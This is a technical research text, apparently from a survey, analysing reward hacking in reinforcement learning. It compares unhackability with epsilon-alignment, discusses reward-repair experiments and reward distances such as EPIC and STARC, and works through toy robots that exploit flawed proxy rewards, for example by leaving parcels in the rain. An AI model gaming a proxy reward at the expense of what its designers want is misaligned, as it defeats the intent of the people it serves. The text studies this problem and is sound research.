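Corollary 4.4 states that the corrected proxy and the true reward are unhackable on the set containing only the proxy's optimal policy and the reference policy. This is far weaker than unhackability on all policies. The set contains only one pair, and the proxy already ranks its optimal policy at least as high as the reference policy, so the corollary adds nothing to Theorem 4.3. An environment with 20 states and four actions has about 6 × 10²³ pairs of deterministic policies, and the corollary covers one of them. It gives no protection if training ends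 at any other policy, for instance because it stopped early. Corollary 4.5 restates the same result as the absence of hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but its proof doesn't show that the corrected proxy correlates with the true reward.

In the glucose experiments, new agents trained on the repaired reward did well at first, but their true performance declined when training continued for much longer than it had during the repair. The longer training presumably reached policies that no one had compared with the reference policy. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, longer training did no harm.

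The main experiments used these three simulators and the tomato gridworld. With nine training runs per method, reward repair did significantly better than every alternative in at least one round in all environments except traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from preferences alone and learning a correction without the special fitting rule. No alternative did significantly better than reward repair after the first round of comparisons. Repaired proxies led to policies that beat the reference policy in all four environments.

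A computer generated the preferences by comparing the total true reward of two runs, with some random errors, so these experiments don't meet the theorem's assumptions about regret and noise. Performance in the gridworld fell when the researchers made the labels noisier, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90 percent of the time was labelled correctly only 75 percent of the time. Repair also failed to reach near-optimal performance there when the initial proxy was a random network, which is unsurprising because such a proxy contains no useful information about the true reward.

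### How much depends on the reference policy

Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one made little difference to reward repair. A poor policy can still provide useful comparisons if it visits the right states, but it is almost worthless as a threshold for success. If the reference policy in the two-state environment is "always left", its true value is 1, the lowest possible, so no proxy can lead to a worse policy and none counts as hackable.

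Any policy that passes has J(π) ≥ J(π_ref), so its regret is at most the reference policy's regret. This limit is 1 for the reference policy in the first example. With "always left" as the reference, it is 4, the largest regret any policy can have. A positive lower bound from Theorem 5.1 lowers the limit by the guaranteed gain, which was only 0.06 for "switch".

Choosing a better reference policy raises the threshold but can weaken the correlation test. Suppose the reference policy is "switch", the best policy. It makes only two kinds of move, so any proxy that gives more reward for moving from left to right than for moving back has a correlation of 1, even if it gives 100 for staying put. The proxy's optimal policy is then very bad, and the penalty can prevent this only by ruling out every departure from "switch". A useful reference policy has to perform well enough to set a meaningful threshold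 and make enough different moves to reveal the proxy's errors.

The threshold also treats all failures alike. Marklund and colleagues use having no agent at all as their baseline, and point out that a robot that knocks over a vase falls below it without causing a catastrophe. They therefore add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which would typically lack the benefits people have built up. They measure how catastrophic an agent is by how far its performance falls from the baseline towards this second point. The definition of Laidlaw and colleagues counts both the language model's fall from 16.37 to 9.16 and the glucose controller's fall from −72.6 to −599 thousand as reward hacking, but gives no way to compare how serious they are.

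## Whether either standard implies the other

Skalse and colleagues present unhackability as one notion of a proxy being "aligned enough", and mention ε-value alignment as an alternative. They say without proof that neither notion implies the other. The claim is correct, as small examples can show. But the two standards are closer than the remark suggests, because an agent that fully optimises an unhackable proxy can lose true value only when policies with different true values tie under the proxy.

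To compare the two standards, we need to put them in the same form. Unhackability relates two rewards, so its closest match is the ε-aligned proxy, not the ε-value aligned policy.

| | ε-aligned proxy | Unhackable pair |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | the proxy's optimal policies | two rewards on a policy set |
| Limits | the amount of true value lost | the order of policies only |
| Policies that matter | those optimal under the proxy | every pair in the set |
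| Where the agent starts | every state separately | average over the starting distribution |
| Ties at the top of the proxy's ranking | must all be good policies | unrestricted |
| Swapping R and R̃ | can change the result | changes nothing |
| Doubling R | doubles the smallest ε | changes nothing |

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* distinguishes cardinal standards, which are based on amounts, from ordinal standards, which are based on order. It argues that safety is naturally ordinal, since a model can predict well and still rank two policies in the wrong order. The examples below support that argument, but they also show that a large loss can go unnoticed even when the order is right.

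### Every state or the starting distribution

An ε-value aligned policy always has regret of at most ε, but low regret limits the shortfall in every state only if every state is a possible starting state. Regret is the average shortfall across states, weighted by starting probability. No shortfall is negative, so no state's weighted shortfall can exceed the regret. If the smallest starting probability is p, and p is positive, a policy with regret ρ falls short by at most ρ/p in any state.

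In the two-state environment, always going right has regret 2 and p is ½, so the bound is 4. The actual worst shortfall is 8/3. If the agent started on the right only once in a hundred runs, the bound would rise to about 135, which is useless because no policy in this environment can lose more than 16/3.

If p is 0, there is no bound. Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent can reach every state, but not that it may start in every state. So a policy can have the highest possible J and still act badly in a state it never enters.

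This difference disappears in tasks with a single choice, such as the household robot's, where there is only one state and regret equals the shortfall. The counterexamples therefore don't depend on how the two standards treat starting states.

### An aligned proxy that reverses preferences

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a true reward of [1, 1.5, 3] for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and a proxy of [1, 1, 1]. Each room adds value under both rewards, so cleaning all three is the only optimal policy under either, and the proxy is exactly aligned. It is still hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way.

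| Policy | J̃ | J |
|---|---|---|
| clean everything | 3 | 5.5 |
| clean the attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |
| clean only the kitchen | 1 | 3 |

This is the only reversal among the 28 pairs of policies, and it lowers the true value by just 0.5. But the definition of alignment doesn't keep the loss this small. If the kitchen were worth 100, cleaning everything would still be the only best policy under the proxy, so ε would still be 0. Moving from the kitchen alone to the attic and bedroom would raise the proxy value by 1 but lower the true value by 97.5.

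The reversal does no harm as long as the robot can clean everything and learns to do so. Suppose instead that its battery lasts long enough for either the kitchen or the attic and bedroom, but not all three. The best remaining policy under the proxy is to clean the attic and bedroom, which earns 0.5 less true reward than cleaning the kitchen, or 97.5 less if the kitchen is worth 100. With the best option gone, a reversal lower in the ranking causes a loss at the optimum.

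*Value Alignment Verification* proposes a practical test for ε-alignment in the driving simulator. The test keeps only comparisons in which the estimated true values differ by at least ε, and an agent passes if its preferences match the person's in every one. With ε = 0.5 and the battery full, such a test could include a comparison of the kitchen with the attic and bedroom. The household robot would then fail, although its original proxy is exactly aligned.

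Passing a complete version of this test would still be strong evidence of ε-alignment. Suppose the robot's strict preferences are right for every pair of policies whose true values differ by at least ε. If one of its optimal policies were worse than the truly best policy by ε or more, the robot would have to rank the best policy strictly higher, which is impossible for an optimal policy, so the loss must be less than ε. In effect, the test checks whether the robot reverses or ties any policies whose true values differ by at least ε, which makes it closer to a version of unhackability with a tolerance than to ε-alignment.

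### An unhackable proxy that permits large losses

The simplest example in the other direction is a constant proxy, which is unhackable with any true reward but makes even the worst policy optimal. A designer is unlikely to choose a constant reward by accident, but a proxy that provides some guidance can fail in the same way. Suppose a delivery robot has three options, and its proxy counts deliveries.

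| Option | R̃ | R |
|---|---|---|
| keep the parcel | 0 | 0 |
| leave it in the rain | 1 | 0.1 |
| hand it over | 1 | 1 |

Both the proxy and the true reward are higher for either kind of delivery than for keeping the parcel. The proxy is the same for the two kinds of delivery, so the rewards are unhackable on these three options. But the robot can still earn the highest proxy value by leaving the parcel in the rain, which loses 0.9 of true reward out of a possible 1.

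The result changes if the robot may also toss a fair coin to decide whether to keep the parcel or hand it over. This mixture has a value of 0.5 under both rewards. Leaving the parcel in the rain has a higher proxy value (1) but a lower true value (0.1), so the rewards are now hackable. The same is true of any mixture that hands over the parcel with a probability strictly between 0.1 and 1.

Allowing mixtures doesn't change ε, because the worst policy that is optimal under the proxy is still to leave the parcel in the rain, and the best policy under the true reward is still to hand it over. The tie was just as dangerous before, but ties don't violate unhackability. Mixtures reveal the problem because they add policies whose proxy values lie between those of the original options.

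Skalse and colleagues describe one omission as safe, with a true reward of [1, 1, 1] and a proxy of [1, 1, 0], but it has the same weakness. These rewards are unhackable on the eight deterministic policies, yet a robot that skips the kitchen still maximises the proxy and loses 1 unit of true reward.

If we swap the two rewards, the loss disappears. With a true reward of [1, 1, 0] and a proxy of [1, 1, 1], the robot cleans everything, which is one of the two best policies under the true reward, so the proxy is exactly aligned. Unhackability is symmetric, so whether the pair is unhackable doesn't depend on which reward is the true one, even though the owner can lose reward in only one of the two cases.

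### Why an unhackable pair shares a best policy

In each of these unhackable pairs, at least one of the proxy's optimal policies is also optimal under the true reward. This holds for every unhackable pair on a finite policy set.

This holds for the reason given at the start of the mixing argument. If no policy π were best under both rewards, a policy that is best under the true reward and one that is best under the proxy would form a reversal.

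Any other proxy-optimal policy ties with π under the proxy, so an agent that reaches the proxy's optimum can lose true value only by ending up with a worse one of these policies. The most it can lose is the largest gap in true value between the tied policies, which was 0.9 for the delivery robot.

If the proxy has only one best policy, that policy must also be the best in the set under the true reward. When the set contains all deterministic policies, the proxy is then exactly aligned in every state, even if the agent can't start in all of them. Two deterministic policies that differ only in a state neither of them enters have the same visit counts and so the same proxy value. If the agent has at least two actions in each state, a unique best policy must therefore enter every state. It must also act optimally from each state it enters, because it has the highest possible J and acting better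 from any of those states would raise J.

The two-state proxies that give r instead of 2 for moving from right to left, with r from 0 to 6, illustrate both cases. If r is above 0, the proxy's only optimal policy is to switch states at every step, so the proxy is exactly aligned. At r = 0, switching ties with always going right, which earns 8/3 less true reward than the best policy when starting from the right state. The smallest ε therefore jumps from 0 to 8/3 when r reaches 0, although the rewards are unhackable both at r = 0 and at small positive r.

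### Removing options and combining proxies

Removing policies from a set can't create a reversal, so the argument for a shared best policy also applies to every non-empty subset. Conversely, if two rewards share a best policy on every non-empty subset, they can't have a reversal, because the two policies in a reversal would form a subset with no shared best policy. On a finite set, two rewards are therefore unhackable exactly when they share a best policy on every non-empty subset. The household robot's proxy was exactly aligned when all eight options were available but didn't meet this condition, which is why the low battery caused a loss.

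The standards also behave differently when a designer averages several proxies. If each proxy is unhackable with respect to the true reward, so is their average. Whenever the true reward ranks σ strictly above π, every proxy gives σ at least as high a value as π, so the average does too.

Exactly aligned proxies don't always have an exactly aligned average. Suppose a robot has three routes, two of them equally good and one bad.

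| Route | R | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| south | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| swamp | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each proxy has a single best route, and that route is optimal under the true reward. But the two best routes differ, and both proxies give the swamp a high score, so a robot that optimises the average of the proxies goes into the swamp.

The missing condition is that the two proxies share an optimal policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that a policy that is optimal under two rewards is also optimal under any sum of them with non-negative weights. If two exactly aligned proxies share an optimal policy, their average reaches its maximum only at policies that maximise both, since any other policy falls short on at least one. All of these policies are optimal under the true reward, so the average is exactly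 aligned.

### All stochastic policies

When the policy set contains all stochastic policies, only a trivial proxy can have harmful ties like the delivery robot's and still be unhackable. By the impossibility theorem, two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on this set must be equivalent.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes rewards that order policies the same way from rewards that have the same optimal policies. The same ordering implies the same optimal policies, but the converse fails. Therefore, if a non-trivial proxy is unhackable with respect to a non-trivial true reward over all stochastic policies, it is exactly aligned.

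This holds in every state, not just on average over the starting distribution. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, equivalent rewards differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and moving reward between an action's possible next states. None of these changes which actions are best in a state. Scaling preserves the order of the actions' values, shaping lowers them all by the same potential, and moving reward between next states leaves each action's expected reward unchanged.

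The remaining cases involve a trivial reward. If the true reward is trivial, all policies are equally good, so every proxy is exactly aligned. If only the proxy is trivial, every policy is optimal under it, so the agent may choose the worst policy under the true reward. When the true reward is non-trivial, a trivial proxy is therefore the only kind that is unhackable over all stochastic policies but not exactly aligned.

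Exact alignment implies much less about the ranking. The two rewards don't even need to have the same optimal policies, since the proxy may leave out some of the truly optimal ones. For example, when the true reward is [1, 1, 0], the household proxy [1, 1, 1] excludes the policy of skipping the kitchen, which is equally good under the true reward.

### Reversals that involve an optimal policy

Alignment does rule out reversals in which a proxy-optimal policy has a true value more than ε below the other policy's. Let π be optimal under an ε-aligned proxy, and suppose it forms a reversal with another policy σ. No policy has a higher proxy value than π, so σ must have the lower proxy value and the higher true value. The difference J(σ) − J(π) can't exceed the regret of π, which is at most ε.

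Moving from any policy to a proxy-optimal one therefore lowers true value by at most ε. If the proxy is exactly aligned, no proxy-optimal policy can be part of a reversal, so the household robot's reversal had to involve two suboptimal policies.

This also gives a simple way to see how the standards overlap. Judged from the starting distribution, a proxy is exactly aligned when it meets two conditions:

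- no reversal involves a proxy-optimal policy;
- all proxy-optimal policies have the same true value.

These conditions are sufficient. Suppose both hold but some policy has a higher true value than a proxy-optimal one. If the two policies tie under the proxy, they violate the condition on true values. If they don't tie, they form a reversal involving a proxy-optimal policy, which the other condition rules out.

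Unhackability guarantees the condition on reversals for every pair of policies, but not the condition on true values. Exact alignment guarantees both conditions at the proxy's optimum but allows any reversals below it. So neither standard implies the other in general, but an unhackable proxy is exactly aligned in this sense if all its optimal policies have the same true value.

### Near-ties under the proxy

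A proxy can satisfy both standards perfectly and still put almost all the true value at risk. Suppose the delivery robot can either hand over a parcel intact or throw it over a fence and break it. The true values are 1 and 0. The proxy counts deliveries and deducts only 0.001 for breakage, so its values are 1 and 0.999.

Both rewards rank handing over the parcel first. If the robot does this with probability q and otherwise throws the parcel, the true value is q and the proxy value is 0.999 + 0.001q. Both values rise with q, so the rewards are also equivalent on all mixtures, and the proxy is exactly aligned. But a robot that breaks every parcel gets a proxy value only 0.001 below the best possible and a true value of 0.

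The island robot with weights of −3 for land and −6.01 for water already showed this weakness in ε-alignment, but its proxy was hackable. The delivery example shows that the weakness can remain when the proxy is unhackable, because a policy with nearly the highest proxy value need not have a high true value.

How much this matters depends on the learning process. The proxy here is the true reward multiplied by 0.001, plus 0.999. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* notes that such a change sometimes does not affect the distribution of learned policies. A learner for which this holds would do as well with the proxy as with the true reward.

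Other learners make errors that don't shrink with the reward. Suppose each trial adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the reward, and the robot compares the average rewards of the two options. After n trials of each, the standard error of the difference is 0.1·√(2/n). Under the proxy, the gap between the options is 0.001, and reducing the standard error to half of that takes 80,000 trials of each. Under the true reward, the gap is 1, and one trial of each gives a standard error of 0.14, well below half the gap.

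Potential shaping raises a similar problem. It preserves the ranking of policies, but it often speeds up learning and changes which policy an agent reaches after a fixed number of steps. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* leaves open the question of when rewards that rank policies the same way tend to produce similar learned policies. So proving that two rewards are equivalent doesn't settle what an agent will learn from them.

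### When rescaling helps

If two non-trivial rewards are equivalent over all stochastic policies, the mixing argument shows that their values satisfy J̃ = aJ + b for some positive a. A policy that falls short of the best proxy value by η then has regret of exactly η/a. In the example with the broken parcel, a is 0.001, so a shortfall of 0.001 means a regret of 1.

Establishing that the rewards are equivalent is the difficult part. A designer who knows they are can find the scale factor *a* by taking any two policies with known, different true values and dividing the difference in proxy value by the difference in true value. The designer can then use *a* to work out how close training must get to the proxy's optimum to keep the true loss acceptable.

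Equivalence on a finite set doesn't justify this calculation. Suppose the robot can also keep the parcel, which is slightly worse than breaking it.

| Option | R̃ | R |
|---|---|---|
| hand it over | 1 | 1 |
| break it | 0.999 | 0 |
| keep it | 0 | −0.01 |

The rewards rank the three options identically, but breaking the parcel has a proxy shortfall of only 0.001 and loses 1 in true value. If the designer estimates a from handing over and keeping the parcel, the result is about 0.99, which suggests a loss of only about 0.001. Measuring the shortfall as a share of the proxy's range doesn't help either, because breaking the parcel gives up only 0.1 percent of the proxy's range but 99 percent of the true reward's range.

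Normalising rewards before comparing them can also hide the near-tie. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses STARC, a distance between rewards that is zero exactly when they order policies identically, so the distance between the proxy and the true reward is zero in the version with only two options. Rescaling to a range from 0 to 1, as in the two-environment test of Brown and colleagues, would also turn this proxy into the true reward.

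Numerical closeness without rescaling does limit the loss near the optimum. If R̃ differs from R by at most δ for every state and action, the argument behind the two-environment test limits the regret of a proxy-optimal policy to 2δ/(1−γ). A policy within η of the best proxy value can lose at most η more, so its regret is at most

η + 2δ/(1−γ).

The two-state proxy that gives 2.001 instead of 2 has δ = 0.001 and γ = ½, so a policy whose proxy return is within η of the optimum loses at most η + 0.004 in true return. This proxy is still hackable. The proxy that barely penalises broken parcels is unhackable, even though it differs from the true reward by up to 0.999. Closeness limits how much true return a near-optimal policy can lose, while unhackability rules out policy changes that raise the proxy return but lower the true return.

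### Conditions and implications

In the table below, loss means regret, and the true reward is assumed to be non-trivial. "No general limit" means the condition alone gives no bound on the loss below the full range of true values. As before, η is the shortfall from the best proxy value, and a is the factor relating differences in J to differences in J̃.

| Condition on the proxy | Loss at its optimum | Reversals | Loss within η of its optimum |
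|---|---|---|---|
| exactly aligned | 0 | possible, but none involves a proxy-optimal policy | no general limit |
| ε-aligned | at most ε | possible; those involving a proxy-optimal policy cost at most ε | no general limit |
| unhackable on all deterministic policies, with one best policy | 0 | none between deterministic policies | no general limit |
| unhackable on all deterministic policies, with several best policies | at most the largest true gap between them | none between deterministic policies | no general limit |
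| unhackable on all stochastic policies and non-trivial | 0 | none | at most η/a |
| trivial on all stochastic policies | up to the full range | none | up to the full range |
| within δ of the true reward for every state and action | at most 2δ/(1−γ) | possible, costing at most 2δ/(1−γ) each | at most η + 2δ/(1−γ) |

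## Graded versions of unhackability and distances between rewards

Unhackability rules out a reversal that lowers true reward by 0.001 just as strictly as one that lowers it by 48, while ε-alignment allows any reversal among policies that are suboptimal under the proxy. A tolerance can connect the two standards, but only if it applies to the right gap and also covers ties.

### Counting only costly reversals

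Skalse and colleagues suggest approximate unhackability, which counts a reversal only if the true values of the two policies differ by more than some ε, but they leave the idea to future work. In the household robot example, with a true reward of [1, 1.5, 3], the proxy [1, 1, 1] passes for ε = 0.5, because the two policies in its only reversal differ in true value by 0.5. If the kitchen is worth 100 instead of 3, ε must be at least 97.5 for the same proxy to pass.

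The tolerance also removes the original definition's odd symmetry between the true reward and the proxy. Suppose [1, 1, 1] is the true reward and [1, 1.5, 3] the proxy. The only reversal is still between the same two policies, but the robot now cleans one room instead of two and loses 1 unit of true reward instead of 0.5.

Ties remain a problem. The delivery robot's proxy, which counts a parcel left in the rain as delivered, reverses no pair among the robot's three options. It passes even for ε = 0, but the robot may still lose 0.9. To catch this, we can define the worst-case loss of a proxy on a policy set as the largest value of

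J(σ) − J(π) over all pairs with J̃(π) ≥ J̃(σ).

This is the largest amount of true value an agent can lose by moving from one policy to another that the proxy ranks at least as high. It is 0.9 for the delivery robot. For the household robot with the kitchen worth 3, it is 2 rather than 0.5, because the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen equally.

If the worst-case loss from a reversal is at most ε, every proxy-optimal policy also has regret of at most ε, because the proxy can't rank the truly best policy above a proxy-optimal one. The converse is false, as the household robot example shows. Its proxy-optimal policies have zero regret, but its worst-case loss is above zero.

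When the policy set contains all stochastic policies, ties need no separate treatment unless the proxy is trivial. The delivery robot's tie became a reversal once the robot could sometimes keep the parcel, and the loss from that reversal approaches 0.9 as the robot keeps the parcel less often. Any other tie can be turned into a reversal in the same way, by mixing the truly better policy with a little of one that the proxy ranks lower. If no policy ranks lower, the truly worse policy can be mixed with a little of one that ranks higher.

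### A tolerance on both gaps

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a graded definition for transition models. Two models are ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the first policy's value is higher by more than ε under one model and the second's is higher by more than ε under the other. The definition therefore ignores a disagreement if the two policies' values differ by at most ε under either model. Both models use the same reward, so the two gaps are in the same units.

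The two-sided tolerance can fail completely when the two rewards have different scales. In the two-state environment, the proxy R̃ = −0.001R reverses every strict preference, and its optimal policies are the worst ones under R, with a regret of 4. But its values range only from −0.005 to −0.001, so no proxy gap exceeds 0.004, and the proxy would satisfy the two-sided definition with ε = 0.01.

Matching the scales does not solve the problem on a finite policy set. Suppose the delivery robot's proxy gives 0 for keeping the parcel, 1 for leaving it in the rain and 0.999 for handing it over. The proxy values and the true values now both range from 0 to 1. The only reversal is between leaving the parcel in the rain and handing it over, and its proxy gap is 0.001. The proxy therefore passes with a two-sided tolerance of 0.001, even though its only optimal policy, leaving the parcel in the rain,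 loses 0.9 in true value.

On the set of all stochastic policies, matching the scales does help. If both rewards are rescaled so that their best and worst policies differ in value by 1, a two-sided tolerance of ε limits regret to 2ε. To see why, let π be a proxy-optimal policy with regret ρ, and let σ be the best policy under the true reward. Consider a mixture that follows the proxy's lowest-ranked policy with probability ρ/2 and σ otherwise. Under the proxy, this mixture scores at least ρ/2 below π. Under the true reward, σ beats π by ρ and mixing lowers its value by at most ρ/2, so the mixture still scores at least ρ/2 above π. If ρ were more than 2ε, both gaps would exceed ε, which the tolerance rules out.

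The delivery example comes very close to this limit. With mixtures allowed, the proxy passes only if the two-sided tolerance is at least about 0.45, half of the 0.9 that the robot loses. However, rescaling requires the designer to know the range of true values.

### Rewards that are close in every entry

The simplest sufficient condition for a small worst-case loss is numerical closeness. If R̃ and R differ by at most δ for every state and action, J̃ and J differ by at most δ/(1−γ) for any policy, as in the two-environment test of Brown and colleagues. The resulting limit on regret extends from proxy-optimal policies to every pair that the proxy ranks. If J̃(π) ≥ J̃(σ), then

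J(σ) ≤ J̃(σ) + δ/(1−γ) ≤ J̃(π) + δ/(1−γ) ≤ J(π) + 2δ/(1−γ).

So if the proxy ranks one policy at least as high as another, the first policy's true return is lower by at most 2δ/(1−γ). Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove the two halves of this argument as separate lemmas in *STARC*. The same argument applies to state values, so R̃ is also an ε-aligned proxy with ε = 2δ/(1−γ). A proxy that is close to the true reward in every entry therefore satisfies tolerant versions of both unhackability and value alignment, on any policy set.

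With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99. An agent can lose this much. Suppose it chooses between the same two actions forever, with true rewards of 0.50 and 0.52, while the proxy gives 0.51 for both. An agent that always takes the worse action loses 0.02 per step, for a discounted total of 0.2 or 2, depending on γ.

Whether 2 is a large loss depends on how much returns differ between policies in the task. If the best and worst policies differ by only 2, the bound allows the agent to end up with the worst one. This is possible even when 2 is small compared with the upper limit on returns, which is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99.

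The bound can also be useless for a perfect proxy. The shaped reward that gives 4 for moving from left to right and 0 otherwise ranks all policies in the two-state environment correctly. But it differs from the true reward by up to 2, so the bound is 8, twice the difference between the best and worst policies. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out that two rewards can be arbitrarily close and still rank policies in opposite orders. For example, 0.001R and −0.001R differ by at most 0.006 in any entry.

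### The safe horizon for transition models

The corresponding result for a wrong transition model has a different dependence on γ. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ now be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions. This is the most by which they can disagree, for any state and action, about the probability that the next state falls in some set. Let h = 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a result by Lobel and Parr (2024), by which the two models' values for any policy differ by at most

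B = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ).

If a pair of policies had gaps of more than ε in opposite directions, the models' disagreements about the two policies would add up to more than 2ε. At least one disagreement would then exceed ε, which is impossible if B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon,

H = [1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which corresponds to γ of about 0.91. As a check, B = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. A simpler sufficient condition, h < √(ε/δ), gives 10, which is almost the same.

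As the horizon grows, the harm from errors in the model grows faster than the harm from errors in the reward. With δ = 0.001, B rises a hundredfold, from about 0.09 at γ = 0.9 to about 9 at γ = 0.99, whereas the bound for rewards rises tenfold. A wrong transition can send the agent to a state that affects every later step, while a wrong reward distorts each step separately.

The safe horizon is exact in the worst case but conservative for most models. The paper compares the theorem's bounds with the largest two-sided reversals in two exploitable pairs of models, using a three-state environment with γ = 0.9. The reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. The two models in each pair differed greatly, with δ above 0.6.

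The two-sided tolerance also matters here, because staying within the safe horizon does not limit the agent's loss to ε. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves a state for good, and h is 11. One action never makes it leave, and another does so with probability 2 percent. A model that puts both probabilities at 1 percent has δ = 0.01, so the pair of models is within the safe horizon for ε = 1. But the model rates the two actions equally, while their true values are 11 and 11/1.2 ≈ 9.17, so an agent that plans with it may pick the worse one and lose 1.83. The argument used for rewards limits such losses to 2B, which is 2 here.

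### EPIC: comparing rewards after removing shaping

A distance between rewards should ignore changes that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as positive scaling and potential shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first well-known distance of this kind, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

One aim of measuring distances between rewards is to judge a learned reward without training an agent on it. A trained agent may do badly because training failed, even if the reward is good, or do well only while its best option is available, as with the household robot when its battery is full.

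EPIC first puts each reward into a canonical form that is the same for all rewards related by shaping:

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + average of [γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. A potential added to state s changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so it cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

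√((1−ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the correlation is perfect and 1 when it is perfectly negative. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar correlation, but this distance removes the shaping first, so it doesn't treat a shaped copy of the true reward as a different reward.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret of a proxy-optimal policy is at most 16K‖R‖/(1−γ) times the EPIC distance. ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is larger when the coverage distribution poorly represents the transitions that the two rewards' optimal policies make. The guarantee holds for any transition probabilities, including those of untested environments. But K is at least 1, so at γ = 0.9 the multiplier is at least 160‖R‖, and the distance has to be very small to guarantee low regret. If the coverage distribution is uniform, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number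 of states, or 1,600 with 20 states and four actions.

### Where EPIC fails

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is unreliable on impossible transitions because its training data never includes them. The paper proposes a distance called DARD, which accounts for the environment's dynamics.

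Skalse, Motwani and colleagues found a more basic problem: in any environment, there are pairs of rewards with an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 0 for which optimising one leads to the worst possible policy under the other. In the two-state environment, for example, actions always succeed, so choosing left never takes the agent to the right-hand state. Suppose a large reward for that impossible transition is added to both 0.001R and −0.001R. If the coverage distribution includes the transition, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is close to 0, because the large shared entry dominates the correlation. But the shared entry never affects any policy's value, so the rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders.

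This doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues' bound, which is proportional to ‖R‖. The impossible transition makes ‖R‖ large, while the difference in return between the best and worst policies stays tiny, so even the worst policy satisfies the bound.

The EPIC distance between two rewards can also be positive even though they always rank policies identically. For example, suppose the only reward is for taking a certain action in a certain state, and it is 1 or 0.1 depending on the next state. A second reward swaps the two amounts. Under either reward, a policy is better the more often it takes that action in that state, whatever the transition probabilities are.

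### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances designed to avoid both failures. Computing one takes three steps.

1. Canonicalise: replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards related by shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible next states.
2. Normalise: divide the result by its size, which removes the scale. A trivial reward becomes zero everywhere in the first step and stays that way.
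3. Measure: compute the distance between the two standardised rewards, for example by adding up the absolute differences.

The simplest way to canonicalise starts from any fixed policy. Compute its state values V under the reward in question, then replace each R(s,a) with

R(s,a) + γ × (expected V of the next state) − V(s).

This is potential shaping with V as the potential. Shaping the original reward by Φ lowers V by Φ in every state, so the two changes cancel.

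The two-state environment allows us to do this by hand. We use the policy that goes left or right with equal probability. Under the true reward, each state gives an average reward of 1.5 and leads to either state equally often, so V = 1.5 + ½V = 3 in both. The canonical reward is therefore R + 1.5 − 3 for each move. In the usual order (stay left, left to right, right to left, stay right), this gives

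−1.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5.

The absolute values add up to 4, and dividing by 4 gives −0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125.

If the proxy rewards only moves from right to left, V under the same policy is ¼ on the left and ¾ on the right. The entry for staying left becomes 0 + ½·¼ − ¼ = −⅛, and the other three are ⅛, ⅜ and −⅜. Their absolute values add up to 1, so the second step changes nothing. Each entry differs from the true reward's by 0.25, so the distance is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Distances range from 0 to 2, with 2 for opposite rewards.

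The table compares this proxy with four others. Worst-case loss is over all stochastic policies, and the best and worst policies differ by 4.

| Proxy | STARC distance | Worst-case loss | Largest regret at the proxy's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| shaped: 4 for left to right, else 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.001 instead of 2 for right to left | 0.00025 | 0.00075 | 0 |
| 0 instead of 2 for right to left | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
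| 1 for right to left, else 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| −0.001R | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The distance ranks these proxies in the same order as the worst-case loss. Regret at the optimum ranks them differently, because the optimal policy for the proxy at distance 1 is also optimal for the true reward, while the one for the proxy at distance 0.5 is not. The loss of 3 comes from switching between two policies that the proxy ranks equally, from one with a true value of 4 to "always left", which has a true value of 1. The first policy always goes right from the left state and goes left from the right state 40 percent of the time.

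### Soundness and completeness

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any two policies with J̃(π) ≥ J̃(σ),

J(σ) − J(π) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d(R, R̃).

A sound distance limits the worst-case loss as a share of the range of true values. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that the loss for some pair of policies is at least L × (max J − min J) × d(R, R̃). When a distance is both sound and complete, the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small.

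They prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. The geometry of visit counts explains why. Each reward is a direction in that space, and every STARC distance matches, up to constant factors, the angle between two rewards after we remove the parts that don't affect how they rank policies. This is also the angle between the two rewards' level planes. The proof that unhackable rewards must be equivalent used the fact that any such angle allows a reversal, where a change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one, and a wider angle allows a larger loss of true reward.

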